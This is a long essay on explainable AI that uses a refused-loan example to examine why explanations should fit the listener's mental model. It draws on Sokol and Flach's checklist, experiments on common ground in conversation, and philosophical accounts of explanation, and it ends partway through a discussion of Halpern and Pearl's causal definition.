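# Mental models in human-machine explanation: why explanations should fit what the listener already knows

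## What does it mean for an explanation to be coherent with the user's mental model?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to make the outputs of computer systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones, such as which borrowers will repay a loan and which will not. The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it. An explainability system is software that explains the outputs or workings of another system, or of itself. Many researchers want such software to produce explanations that are coherent with the explainee's mental model, which roughly means that an explanation should fit what the explainee already believes about how things work. This definition leaves out a lot, which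 the example of a refused loan can illustrate.

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. She changed jobs last spring, takes home $2,950 a month and is still paying off three earlier loans. The bank runs her details through a classifier and turns her down. When she asks why, the bank could send her a chart with twenty bars, one for each input to the classifier, each labelled with a number such as +0.31 or −0.07. These numbers are SHAP values, which come from a common technique for dividing a model's output among its inputs. Or the bank could send her one sentence saying that it would have approved her if she had paid off one of her three loans before applying. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change.

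Both answers may correctly describe the same classifier. The applicant can use the sentence because she knows what a loan is and that she has three, and she already assumes that lenders dislike debt. To read the chart, she would need to know what the score measures, what zero stands for and whether 0.31 is a lot. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case, SHAP values sent to a lay person after a credit refusal, as its example of an incoherent explanation.

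### What a mental model is

The applicant's background knowledge is whatever she knows or believes when she receives the explanation. Some of it consists of isolated facts, such as the size of her rent. Other parts fit together into what psychologists call a mental model, a person's internal picture of how something works, which the person uses to predict and reason about it.

Discussions of mental models usually start with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out possible actions on it before taking them. An engineer can imagine a train crossing a bridge to test the design, which costs less than building real bridges to see which ones hold. A model in Craik's sense need not look like the thing it represents, as long as its parts are related in the same way. Kelvin's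 tide predictor was an assembly of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it worked because it combined oscillations as the tide does. Craik also thought that every such model must break down somewhere because it differs from the process it imitates.

Forty years later, Philip Johnson-Laird equated understanding a phenomenon with having a working model of it in the mind. Martens and colleagues build on that tradition when they define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. Donald Norman, who observed people doing a variety of tasks, found that their mental models were incomplete and unstable, since people forget the details, and he thought people's ability to "run" them was severely limited. The applicant's model of lending is probably similar. She can run it to make simple predictions ("if I earned more, they would say yes"), but it will be wrong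 in places she has never had reason to examine.

Mental models also differ in depth. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a thing, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural model also knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats a filament. The functional model is enough for most purposes, but it doesn't explain why the bulb sometimes stays dark. Our applicant has a functional model of borrowing (fill in the form, attach the payslips, wait), which doesn't explain why she was refused. Ordinary use may not teach her the rest, since in the paper's study, five days of using a piece of software did not measurably improve people's understanding of how it worked.

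### Her model of credit and her model of the classifier

The applicant's mental model could mean her beliefs about credit or her beliefs about the system that turned her down. She believes that lenders want their money back, that income helps an application, and that debt hurts it. She may also imagine that the system works like a careful loan officer and weighs the whole application together. An explanation can fit her beliefs about credit and clash with her beliefs about the system, or the reverse.

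If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan on an income of $3,000, she won't be surprised that income matters. But she will be baffled that fifty dollars could decide the outcome, unless she knows that some classifiers cut a quantity at a fixed threshold and treat everyone below it alike. Suppose the bank instead tells her that she would have got the loan had she asked for a *larger* sum. This could be true of a classifier trained on records in which the big loans happened to go to people who repaid. She may find this behaviour believable if she thinks of the system as copying patterns from old records, but it contradicts what she believes about credit.

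Martens and colleagues make the same distinction between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". They point out that a classifier can predict well from proxies, which are data that merely correlate with the real causes. The answer to the first question may therefore be a poor answer to the second, and people who ask for an explanation often expect to hear about the real causes.

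If the explanation conflicts with her understanding of the software, she needs to learn something about the software. If it conflicts with her understanding of credit, either she is mistaken or the classifier has picked up an odd pattern, and the bank should find out which.

### The claim of Sokol and Flach

Computer scientists Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach did much to popularize coherence as an aim in this field. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), they argue that people communicate effectively and efficiently in daily life because they share background knowledge about the world, which Sokol and Flach describe as "a mental model of how to interact with the world and other people". Interactions between humans and machines often lack this shared knowledge, so they feel unnatural and frustrating. Sokol and Flach conclude that the creators of interactive explainability systems should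 try to make those systems coherent with the explainee's mental model, to reduce this problem as much as possible.

They write that full coherence may not be achievable in general, but that modelling even a small part of the user's mental model can make a significant difference. They think the task is easier for an explainability system than for a general-purpose assistant because the explainability system has a narrow purpose. Their confidence comes partly from having built and demonstrated Glass-Box, a voice-operated explainer of credit decisions.

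The opening step has less support than it appears to. Sokol and Flach cite only a study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which 62 people used a music recommender for five days. Half of them first received an extra 15 minutes of instruction on how the program chose its songs, and the researchers then tested how well everyone understood it. The study is good evidence that a short lesson can improve a person's model of a machine. But it didn't examine conversation between people, so it provides little evidence about why two friends can explain things to each other in half a sentence. That claim needs support from research on conversation. Kulesza and colleagues also taught people to understand the software, whereas Sokol and Flach want the software to accommodate people.

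The inference also has a gap. Shared knowledge between friends is mutual, in that each knows what the other knows and counts on it. A bank's software with an accurate record of an applicant's beliefs would provide this in only one direction. Whether that is enough is an empirical question that the argument does not settle.

### Coherence as a property on a checklist

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) sets out a long checklist for describing explainability methods and lists coherence as usability property U7. Sokol and Flach write that users often have prior knowledge and beliefs about the subject, "their mental model of the domain", and that an explanation should be consistent with these. This is narrower than the wording in their other paper, where the mental model was about the world and other people rather than about credit. The study they borrow the term from used it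 for people's beliefs about a piece of software.

On their account, how much coherence matters depends on what the user expected. If the applicant thought she would be refused, she will mostly not care about the reasoning, unless it is badly flawed or contradicts common knowledge. If she expected to get the money, she will compare the explanation with her own model to see where they differ, and the explainer should find that gap and fill it. Meeting U7 therefore takes more than agreeing with the user's model. An explanation that supplied the one thing she was missing and left the rest of her model unchanged would meet it very well.

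Sokol and Flach add that a system can achieve coherence only if the explainee's mental model is part of the system, since otherwise "there is nothing to be coherent with". Taken literally, this is too strong, because the applicant has beliefs whether or not the bank has a record of them, and the one-sentence explanation fitted them although nobody had asked her anything. But without such a record, a system cannot aim at coherence with a particular person. This record of what the user is assumed to know, believe and want is usually called a user model. Sokol and Flach in effect allow for coherence without one, because they also ask that explanations at least be coherent with universal laws, such as the ordering of numbers. For example, an explanation that required an income both above $3,000 and below $2,500 would fail for every applicant.

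Coherence (U7) depends on personalisation (U10), another property on the checklist, because the system has to model the user's background knowledge before it can adapt an explanation to it. The system can gather that knowledge during the exchange, or its designers can build it in beforehand. Coherence also has to be balanced against novelty (U8). "Banks prefer customers who can repay" is coherent with what the applicant believes, but it is worthless to her because she already knows it. Sokol and Flach want explanations to point to something surprising or abnormal while staying consistent with the user's mental model "as long as it is correct". This condition leaves open what to do when the model is wrong. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, they warn that getting the balance between novelty and coherence wrong could make the user lose trust in the system.

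A parsimonious explanation (U11) fills the most gaps with the fewest arguments, and one way to do this is to leave out what the listener already knows. A loan applicant, for example, doesn't need to be told what a loan is. Complexity (U9) is a separate property, since a single line of jargon is short but can still be too hard to understand. Sokol and Flach give the example of a medical diagnosis, which for a general audience should mention symptoms the patient can observe and leave out the underlying biology.

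An explanation can be coherent with the user's mental model and still be useless. "Had you been ten years older" is short, simple and consistent with what most people believe about lenders, but the applicant can't act on it. Sokol and Flach cover this separately, under actionability (U5), where they too contrast a borrower's age with the number of outstanding loans.

They consider personalisation, and the properties that depend on it, the hardest item on the list to satisfy. The sheet they filled in for LIME, a well-known method that uses a simple linear model to approximate a classifier near a single case, supports this view. They recorded that LIME does not model coherence, does not consider novelty and offers no personalisation.

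### Background knowledge inside the definition

In later work background knowledge moves from the list of desirable extras into the definition. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as whatever leads the explainee to understanding, and they write it as a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

This expression cannot be used to calculate anything. The vertical bar can be read as "given", as in conditional probability, so the expression means that a person comes to understand a system through reasoning about transparent information in light of what the person already knows. Either the person or the system may do the reasoning.

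Suppose the bank's classifier is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in "approve" or "refuse". If the tree has five questions, the bank could print it. The applicant would then need to know enough about machine learning to follow a path through the tree and enough about the domain to understand the questions, two kinds of background knowledge that Sokol and Flach distinguish. A tree with five hundred questions is just as transparent, but printing it would explain nothing to her. An algorithm then has to do the reasoning. It can search the tree for a nearby path that ends in "approve" and report how that path differs from hers, which is one way to produce the sentence about paying off a loan.

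A system can therefore be explainable only to a particular audience. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) reach a similar view in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, using an example from medicine. They define explainability relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, because a small regression model that trained clinicians understand easily may mean nothing to their patients.

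Sokol and Flach acknowledge that the formula assumes the explainee's background knowledge already matches the form in which the information is presented. When it does not, they suggest translating the information into terms the person knows. But people do not always notice the mismatch. Sokol and Flach report a finding by Bell and colleagues that lay people who look at a drawing of a decision tree tend to assume that the question at the top is the most important. The drawing makes sense to them, but their assumption is not necessarily true.

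### Other things that go by the name of coherence

Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) remark in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* that "coherence" has no single clear definition. Martens and colleagues, for example, call an explanation incoherent if it is too complex for the user, if it conflicts with the user's mental model without making clear why, or if its parts are inconsistent. These faults need different remedies.

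An explanation's internal consistency depends only on what it says. If the bank's letter counts the applicant's new job against her in one paragraph and in her favour in the next, the letter is flawed no matter who reads it.

Dix and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a system's successive explanations are consistent with each other. They test this by treating an old explanation as a rule, applying it to a new case and comparing the result with the system's actual decision. Suppose the bank tells the applicant in March that she would have got the loan on $3,000 a month. She finds extra shifts and reapplies in June on $3,100, but the bank refuses her again, this time because of her three loans. The March explanation, read as a rule, predicts approval. The mismatch may have an innocent cause, since the bank may have retrained the classifier in May or she may have asked for more money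 this time, and many explanations hold only for cases close to the one that prompted them. But nobody told her in March that the explanation might not hold later. By June that explanation is part of her mental model of the bank, so the inconsistency also conflicts with her mental model.

Faithfulness, a separate property that Sokol and Flach list as soundness (U1), is how accurately an explanation describes what the system did. When a second, simpler model produces the explanations, they propose measuring soundness by comparing that model's outputs with the classifier's, a test that involves no user. Martens and colleagues illustrate unfaithfulness with a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the classifier does not use it. Our applicant, who changed jobs last spring, would find that explanation entirely coherent, but she would probably take the true one, about asking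 for a larger loan, for a mistake.

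## How does shared knowledge make conversation between people efficient?

Sokol and Flach begin their case for coherence by claiming that people who share background knowledge can explain things to each other quickly. Psychologists have tested this claim since the 1960s, often by giving two people a task they can do only by talking and then counting the words they use.

Suppose the woman whose bank refused her a loan phones her sister and says, "It was the car loan." Those five words are enough because the sister knows about the application and the three older loans, and remembers which one worried them both. A colleague who knew none of this would need several sentences.

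### Why "we both know it" is not enough

Common ground is what the people in a conversation all know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought the term into the study of conversation in the 1970s. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, used a story about a cinema to show that communication can fail when people know the same thing but don't take each other to know it.

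The Roxy is showing a different Marx Brothers film every night for a week. Ann wants to ask Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*. What has to be true for Bob to think of the same film?

Ann has to know which film is showing, but that isn't enough for Bob to understand her question. Suppose they read the early edition of the newspaper together, and it lists *A Day at the Races*. Later Ann alone sees the late edition, which corrects the listing to *Monkey Business*. If she then asks her question, Bob will think she means *A Day at the Races*.

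So Bob has to know about the correction too. Suppose he finds it himself and circles it in red. Ann then sees the circle and recognises it as his, but Bob doesn't know she has seen it. Both now know that the film is *Monkey Business*, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Her question can still fail, because Bob thinks she still believes the early edition and will probably think she is asking about *A Day at the Races*.

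Another version of the story fixes this problem but creates a new one. Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then, without Bob noticing, watches him find the mark. Now she knows that he knows that she has seen the correction. But Bob doesn't know she was watching, so as far as he can tell, Ann thinks he still believes the early edition. He could reasonably conclude that she means the film she expects him to have in mind. Clark and Marshall add another version with a mirror and describe how to construct more. However many layers of "Ann knows that Bob knows" are in place, there is a possible case in which the next layer is missing and Bob misunderstands the question.

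Philosophers say that two people have mutual knowledge of a fact when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. This creates a puzzle, because checking infinitely many conditions would take forever, yet people produce phrases like "the movie at the Roxy" in a second or two.

Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally check the first few layers and assume the rest hold, though they think this happens occasionally. People find such statements very hard to think about, especially beyond the fourth layer. Clark and Marshall also cite a study in which fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe a cartoon of one person thinking about another person thinking about the first one's thoughts. Children of six to eight already use phrases like "the dog" appropriately much of the time, so they probably aren't working through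 the layers.

Clark and Marshall's own answer, which they adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, is that people look for a situation that justifies every layer at once. Ann and Bob mutually know some fact if there is a basis for it that meets three conditions:

1. Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each of them that the other has reason to believe this too.
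3. The basis indicates the fact to both of them.

Imagine that Ann and Bob sit facing each other across a table with a lit candle between them, and that each sees the other looking at it. If Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention and can reason normally, the scene gives her a basis for treating the candle's presence as mutual knowledge. She doesn't need to work out what Bob knows about what she knows, and so on, because the same scene would support as many of these layers as she liked. If she and Bob had read the correction in the newspaper together, her question about the film would have been safe for the same reason.

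Shared surroundings, as with the candle, are the strongest basis for shared knowledge. People can also rely on earlier talk. Once Ann has said "I bought a candle yesterday", she can say "the candle", though she now has to assume that Bob both heard and understood her. Belonging to the same community also gives people shared knowledge. Two people who recognise each other as educated Americans can each assume that the other has heard of George Washington. But they can use "the church" to mean a university's church only if both know that they both belong to that university. People also combine these sources. Ann can say that she bought a candle but "the wick" had broken off, because everyone in her community knows that candles have wicks.

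A bank that writes to a stranger has little besides the person's community from which to infer what they know. Clark and Marshall acknowledge that communities have no sharp boundaries and that a speaker can be much surer that members know some facts than others. Everyone may know what a loan is, but it's less clear who knows what a credit score measures.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1967 that conversation works because speakers try to cooperate and listeners count on them to do so. He described this cooperation with four maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). They should also make their contributions "as informative as is required" and no more so (quantity), as Clark and Bangerter (2004) word it in *Changing ideas about reference*.

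To follow the maxim of quantity, a speaker has to estimate what the listener knows. The applicant's "It was the car loan" gives her sister the one fact she was missing, but her colleague would need the full story. If the sister got the full story, she would wonder why she was hearing it again. She might look for a hidden point, since listeners who expect cooperation tend to assume that a speaker has a reason for saying more than necessary.

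Relevance depends on what the listener knows in the same way. If a friend asks the applicant to lunch and she answers, "The bank closes at two," the friend needs to know that she has to go to the bank today to understand that she is declining. Otherwise, her answer seems unrelated to the invitation.

In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) named this fitting of utterances to particular listeners "audience design." In one of their examples, a speaker points at an empty chair and says, "That woman is named Veronica." Only people who saw the woman sitting there a moment ago will understand.

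Grice's maxims describe a good contribution to a conversation, but not how a speaker finds out what the listener knows. A speaker could work this out in advance, as a textbook author has to, but in conversation it is easier to say something and see how the listener reacts.

### Twelve figures and an ice skater

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this in eight pairs of Stanford students. The students in each pair sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made of simple geometric shapes that might suggest a person or an animal but has no established name. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange their own cards to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did the task six times with the same figures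 in new orders, which took about 25 minutes in all.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The number of turns a director took to get one figure placed fell from 3.7 to about one. Despite this speed, the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures over the whole session.

One director's descriptions of a single figure became shorter over six rounds. In the first round he said it looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second he said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", his voice rising at the end. In the third he still mentioned the two arms, but no longer as a question. In the fourth and fifth he said the next one was "the ice skater", and in the sixth he said only "The ice skater."

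The director first says "a person" because the matcher might not see the figure that way. In his later descriptions, he treats this way of seeing it as settled, so he can say "the". In the second round, he uses a rising tone to ask for confirmation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that this series is unusually smooth, because the director needed only one turn in each round. Most figures took more negotiation at the start.

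They describe the negotiation as a cycle of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a description, which the matcher can accept by saying "okay" or by letting the director move on. If the matcher doesn't accept it, one of them has to repair, expand or replace the description, and the cycle repeats until both are satisfied. One director called a figure "the rabbit" and got only a drawn-out "uh" in reply, so he added that it was asleep and seemed to have ears. Another described someone carrying something that stuck out to the left. His matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and used her description in the next round.

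The share of placements settled with a single description and a simple acceptance rose from 18% in the first round to 88% by the fifth. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use the term "grounding" for the process by which people keep their common ground up to date. People check and signal that the listener has understood something, so that both can rely on it afterwards. They continue until they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. Directions to a house, for example, require better understanding than small talk at a party.

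Grounding also changes what counts as efficient. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the two people minimise their *joint* effort, whereas an older view held that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will identify the right object. Minimising joint effort sometimes means starting with a phrase that the speaker suspects is inadequate. The speaker may have no time to compose a better one, or not know what the listener would accept. The two then spend less effort together if the speaker tries "the rabbit" and lets the listener object.

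Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs support this view by comparing descriptions within rounds. In the first round, descriptions got shorter by 4.6 words with each position, partly because fewer figures remained to confuse with the target. In the sixth round, they got shorter by only 0.4 words. They argue that the decline should have been equally steep in both rounds if speakers simply said enough to rule out the remaining figures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because directors in the sixth round averaged only eight words a figure, and a decline of 4.6 words over 11 steps would have required them to cut about 50.

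### A larger replication

Eight pairs of students from one university is a small sample. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) ran the task online with the same 12 figures and analysed 83 pairs. Their participants typed instead of speaking. The computer highlighted one figure at a time for the director, the matcher clicked on a guess, and both then saw whether the guess was right.

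Descriptions again became much shorter over the six rounds, although people used fewer words overall, probably because they had to type. Matchers wrote back less and less, with 75% sending at least one message in the first round and only 4% in the last.

The larger sample also let Hawkins and colleagues examine how descriptions get shorter. Directors cut their description of a figure more if the matcher had picked it correctly in the previous round than if the matcher had got it wrong. They seem to have kept track of which descriptions had worked, rather than just taking more care for a while after any error, because they didn't write more about whichever figure came immediately after one. However, errors didn't fall on figures at random, so some of the difference may come from harder figures needing more words for longer.

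A word that a director had used for only one figure in the first round was more likely to end up in the final label than a word used for many. Different pairs also settled on different labels for the same figure. Some called one figure "ghost" while others called it "angel" or "flying", and each pair tended to stick with its choice. The pairs' efficiency depended on what the partners had learned from each other, so an outsider who was fluent in English and could see all the figures would still not know which one a given pair meant by "flying".

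### Partners who do not share the history

The descriptions may also get shorter just because the director has practiced, with the partner hardly mattering. By the sixth round, the director has described every figure five times and has a good phrase ready for each.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested this by changing the partner. A director did six rounds with one matcher and then six more with a second, using the same figures. The conditions differed in where the second matcher had been during the first six rounds. Some sat silently beside the director, where they could make eye contact and see the figures. Some watched and listened over a video link from the next room, with the director's knowledge. Others sat behind the director, where they could hear the conversation but not see the figures, and the rest did something unrelated in another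 room. Each condition had eight groups of three students.

| Where the second matcher had been | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Seconds for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 |
| Watching by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 |
| Hearing only | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 |
| Elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 |

Practice helped a little. Directors whose second matcher was a complete newcomer had used 40.7 words per figure in their first round with the original matcher, and they used 30.4 in their first round with the newcomer. After that round, the second series went much like the first. The directors already had short names for the figures, but they went back to long descriptions for someone who hadn't learned those names.

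Hearing the conversation without seeing the figures did not help the second matcher, who could hear "the stair climber" a dozen times and still not know which shape it meant. Directors used more words with matchers who had only listened than with complete newcomers, a result Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark do not really explain.

The people who sat beside the director and those who watched by video had all seen and heard everything, and the director knew it. Even so, directors were slower and wordier with the video watchers, and less willing to treat the names as settled. They used forms like "the stair climber" or "stair climber" in 86% of their opening references with people who had sat beside them, but in only 50% with video watchers.

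Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that directors were surer of their common ground with people who had taken part in the conversation, even silently, than with people who merely had the same information. Similarly, Ann and Bob both knew the name of the film but could still misunderstand each other. The evidence is thin, however, because the video condition used students from a different university, and the difference in word counts between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. The difference in time was clear.

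In the tangram task, information without participation saved roughly half as many words as participation did, compared with complete newcomers. This suggests that a bank's one-sided record of a customer's beliefs would be useful, but less useful than shared knowledge. This is only an analogy, since a human spectator differs from a database in many ways.

### New Yorkers and outsiders

In the tangram task, everyone starts out equally ignorant, but explanations usually pass between people who know different amounts. Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied this situation in *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987), using postcards of New York landmarks instead of tangrams. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't, and the researchers paired them in every combination without telling them about their partner's background.

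The partners usually discovered whether the other person knew New York within the first few postcards, mainly from the way that person talked. A director who identifies a building by name alone probably knows the city. A matcher who places the card at once probably knows it too, while one who asks what the building looks like probably doesn't. Directors who describe the shape of a famous skyscraper without naming it reveal that they are unfamiliar with the city.

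People then adjusted to their partners. New Yorkers who were directing outsiders gradually relied less on names and more on what the picture showed. They often gave a name together with a description, so their partners could learn it. Outsiders who worked with New Yorkers learned names and began to use them. Pairs of New Yorkers were the most efficient, since a name was enough for both of them. Mixed pairs needed extra words to close the gap in knowledge, but they closed much of it without explicit teaching.

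This is better evidence for Sokol and Flach's opening claim than the music recommender study they cite. It also complicates the claim, because the New Yorkers began with a guess about what their partners knew and corrected it within minutes, based on their partners' reactions.

### Speakers who forget what the listener lacks

So far speakers look rather good at taking their listeners into account. Other experiments are less flattering.

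In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, then a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads as they tapped, and they apparently couldn't imagine what the taps sounded like without it.

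Economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber had described the same kind of error a year earlier under the name "the curse of knowledge". People who know something find it hard to set that knowledge aside when they predict what less informed people will think. The curse affects anyone who explains things, because they know something their listeners don't.

Failures like those in tapping also occur in ordinary speech. People pronounce a word less clearly when they repeat it, which is harmless if the listener has already heard it once. *Controlling the intelligibility of referring expressions in dialogue* (2000), by Ellen Gurman Bard and colleagues, used recordings of people guiding partners along a route on a map. The researchers cut single words out of the recordings and asked other people to identify them. The second mention of a landmark was less intelligible than the first,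 even when the speaker had moved on to a new partner who had never heard the first. How clearly speakers pronounced a word depended on what they had already said, regardless of who was listening.

The psychologist Boaz Keysar has argued that people begin from their own point of view and correct for the listener's only afterwards, if they have time. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, William Horton and Keysar (1996) asked people to describe a shape on a screen to a listener. The speaker could also see a second shape, such as a larger circle. Calling the first shape "the small circle" makes sense only if the listener can see the larger one too. Speakers who could take their time used such comparisons more often when the listener could see both shapes. Among speakers who had to start talking quickly, the difference disappeared.

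Listeners have the same difficulty. In a later experiment by Keysar and colleagues, a director asked people to move objects around a set of shelves, some of which the director couldn't see into. When the director asked for "the small candle", people often looked first at the smallest candle, and sometimes reached for it, even though the director couldn't see it and so must have meant a different one. Critics objected that the hidden candle was also the best match for the words. When Joy Hanna and colleagues (2003) made the hidden and visible objects match equally well, listeners favoured the visible one early on, though the hidden one still distracted them. This suggests that people use common ground early but incompletely.

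### Feedback and the obvious cases

Some of the tangram results fit Keysar's view. A director who talks to the same matcher for six rounds shares the whole history of the labels with them, so even a director who considered only their own perspective would end up saying "the ice skater". The shorter descriptions alone therefore can't show that directors think about their partners.

The experiment with second matchers separates what the director knows from what the partner knows. Directors gave complete newcomers long descriptions, and only about 10% of their opening references treated a name as settled. But with the silent companions, every director treated the first figure's name as settled before the companion had said anything about the figures. Directors who considered only their own knowledge would have treated both kinds of partner alike.

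But these cases were easy, because a director will almost certainly notice that a stranger has just walked in. In the experiments where speakers adapted poorly, they had to remember a smaller difference, such as which shapes the other person could see, or had to do so in a hurry. Pronunciation may be too fast and automatic for anyone to adjust word by word. So people do adapt to their listeners, most reliably when the difference in knowledge is obvious and they have time to think about it.

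When speakers don't know what a listener knows, they depend on feedback. Listeners in Newton's tapping study couldn't stop the tapper to ask for a hint. In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer ran an early version of the figure-naming task and found that speakers shortened their descriptions less if the listener couldn't answer. In the postcard task, New Yorkers could correct a wrong first guess about their partners because the partners could object.

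However, listeners don't always object when they don't understand a phrase. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a speaker who uses a phrase confidently puts pressure on the listener to accept it. Asking for clarification would imply that the speaker had explained badly or that the listener should have known what the phrase meant. So people sometimes say "okay" to things they haven't understood, hoping the meaning will become clear later.

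## Why does a good explanation depend on what the listener already knows?

A fire breaks out in a factory room where a machine grinds metal. The company normally keeps the room full of nitrogen, because the grinder throws sparks and most things can't burn without oxygen. A visitor who doesn't know about the nitrogen asks why there was a fire, and the foreman tells her that the grinder threw a spark. When the grinder's operator asks the same question, the foreman tells him that oxygen got in through a worn door seal.

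The fire needed both the spark and the oxygen, so both answers are true. But neither would have helped if the foreman had given each answer to the other person, because the visitor already assumed that the room contained air, and the operator has watched the grinder throw sparks for years.

The conversation experiments show that speakers often adjust what they say to what a listener knows, but they don't show whether the foreman gave two explanations or told two people different parts of the same one. Some philosophers think nothing counts as an explanation until we specify who is asking and what that person knows. Others think that the explanation is a fact about the fire, and that the listener only affects how much of it the foreman needs to mention.

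### Van Fraassen on why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen would say that the visitor and the operator used the same words to ask different questions. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that the wording alone doesn't settle what someone is asking. For example, "because he was hungry" is a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" if the question means "why did he eat it instead of handing it back to Eve?", but not if it means "why the apple and not some other fruit?"

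In van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic, which is the fact to be explained; a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind; and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the asker wants. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" is an impudent answer if the father wants to know whether they are expecting guests, but a sensible one if they are rewiring the house and he is afraid he has caused a short circuit.

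People also ask why-questions against a background of theories and facts that they and their audience accept. Van Fraassen calls this background knowledge K. A question arises only if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every possible answer. People also use K to grade an answer. They consider how probable the answer is given K, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer does better.

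The contrast can determine whether a question has an answer. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small share of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and her other sons don't, a doctor can point to his syphilis. But suppose someone has just learned that every member of the son's country club has untreated syphilis, and asks why only he got paresis. The medical facts are the same, but the doctor has no answer, because the other members have syphilis too.

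Van Fraassen's account of background knowledge has a gap. The operator knows there was a fire, so given everything he knows, its probability is already 1 and no answer can raise it. People therefore have to grade answers using only part of their background knowledge K, and van Fraassen admits he can't say much about how they select that part.

In 1987, the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the bigger objection that van Fraassen restricts the relevance relation so little that an odd enough choice of relation would let almost anything explain almost anything. He says that context only selects among factors that science already counts as relevant, but his formal definition doesn't include this limit. He even lets witches' spells count as relevant to some questions, and rules them out only when grading the answers.

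### Gärdenfors on surprise

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1980) also judges explanations relative to what someone knows. His central requirement is that an explanation should make the fact it explains more believable. This seems odd at first, because people who ask why something happened already believe that it did.

Gärdenfors's solution is to imagine the person's beliefs with that one fact removed, and ask how surprising it would then be. Páez (2008), in *Artificial explanations*, sets out the full definition from Gärdenfors's later book, *Knowledge in Flux*. Let B be the person's actual degrees of belief and B⁻ their degrees of belief once the fact is gone. An explanation has to meet two conditions:

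B⁻(fact, given the explanation) > B⁻(fact)

B(explanation) < 1

The second condition means that the person must not already be certain of the explanation. Suppose the visitor, before the alarm, would have put the chance of a fire that day at 1 in 10,000, or at 1 in 200 if she had known about the sparks. The sparks then explain the fire to her. They can't explain it to the operator, who is certain of them and has already allowed for them. The oxygen explains the fire to him because learning about it makes a fire he thought nearly impossible seem likely.

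Van Fraassen disagrees that a good answer has to raise the probability of the outcome it explains. He imagines a thousand possible outcomes, of which ten have a 9.9% chance each and the other 990 share the remaining 1%. Suppose an answer lowers the first outcome to 9% and puts every other outcome at about 0.1%. The first outcome is now far more probable than any other, whereas before nine others were just as likely. He thinks such an answer can be a good one.

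Páez also argues that Gärdenfors has described what justifies a belief, which isn't always what explains a fact. An old sailor who has watched the tides all his life is practically certain that the tide will rise at noon. Newton's law of gravitation will help him understand why it does without making him any more certain. A tourist in the Sahara would find a storm much less surprising if someone had told her that the barometer was falling, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

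I find the barometer case harder to answer because both the surprise and the listener are ordinary. It suggests that a theory of explanation has to include causes as well as beliefs.

### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

In *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005), computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep Gärdenfors's idea that explanations are relative to a person's state of knowledge. They add causes by defining explanations with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations describing what depends on what.

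In the factory, the equation might be that there is a fire if there is both a spark and oxygen, or if a certain chemical leaks that ignites by itself and burns without air. The example needs an alternative like this because, as Halpern and Pearl point out, if two things together are the only possible cause of a fire, anyone who sees the fire can work out that both were present, and nothing remains to explain.

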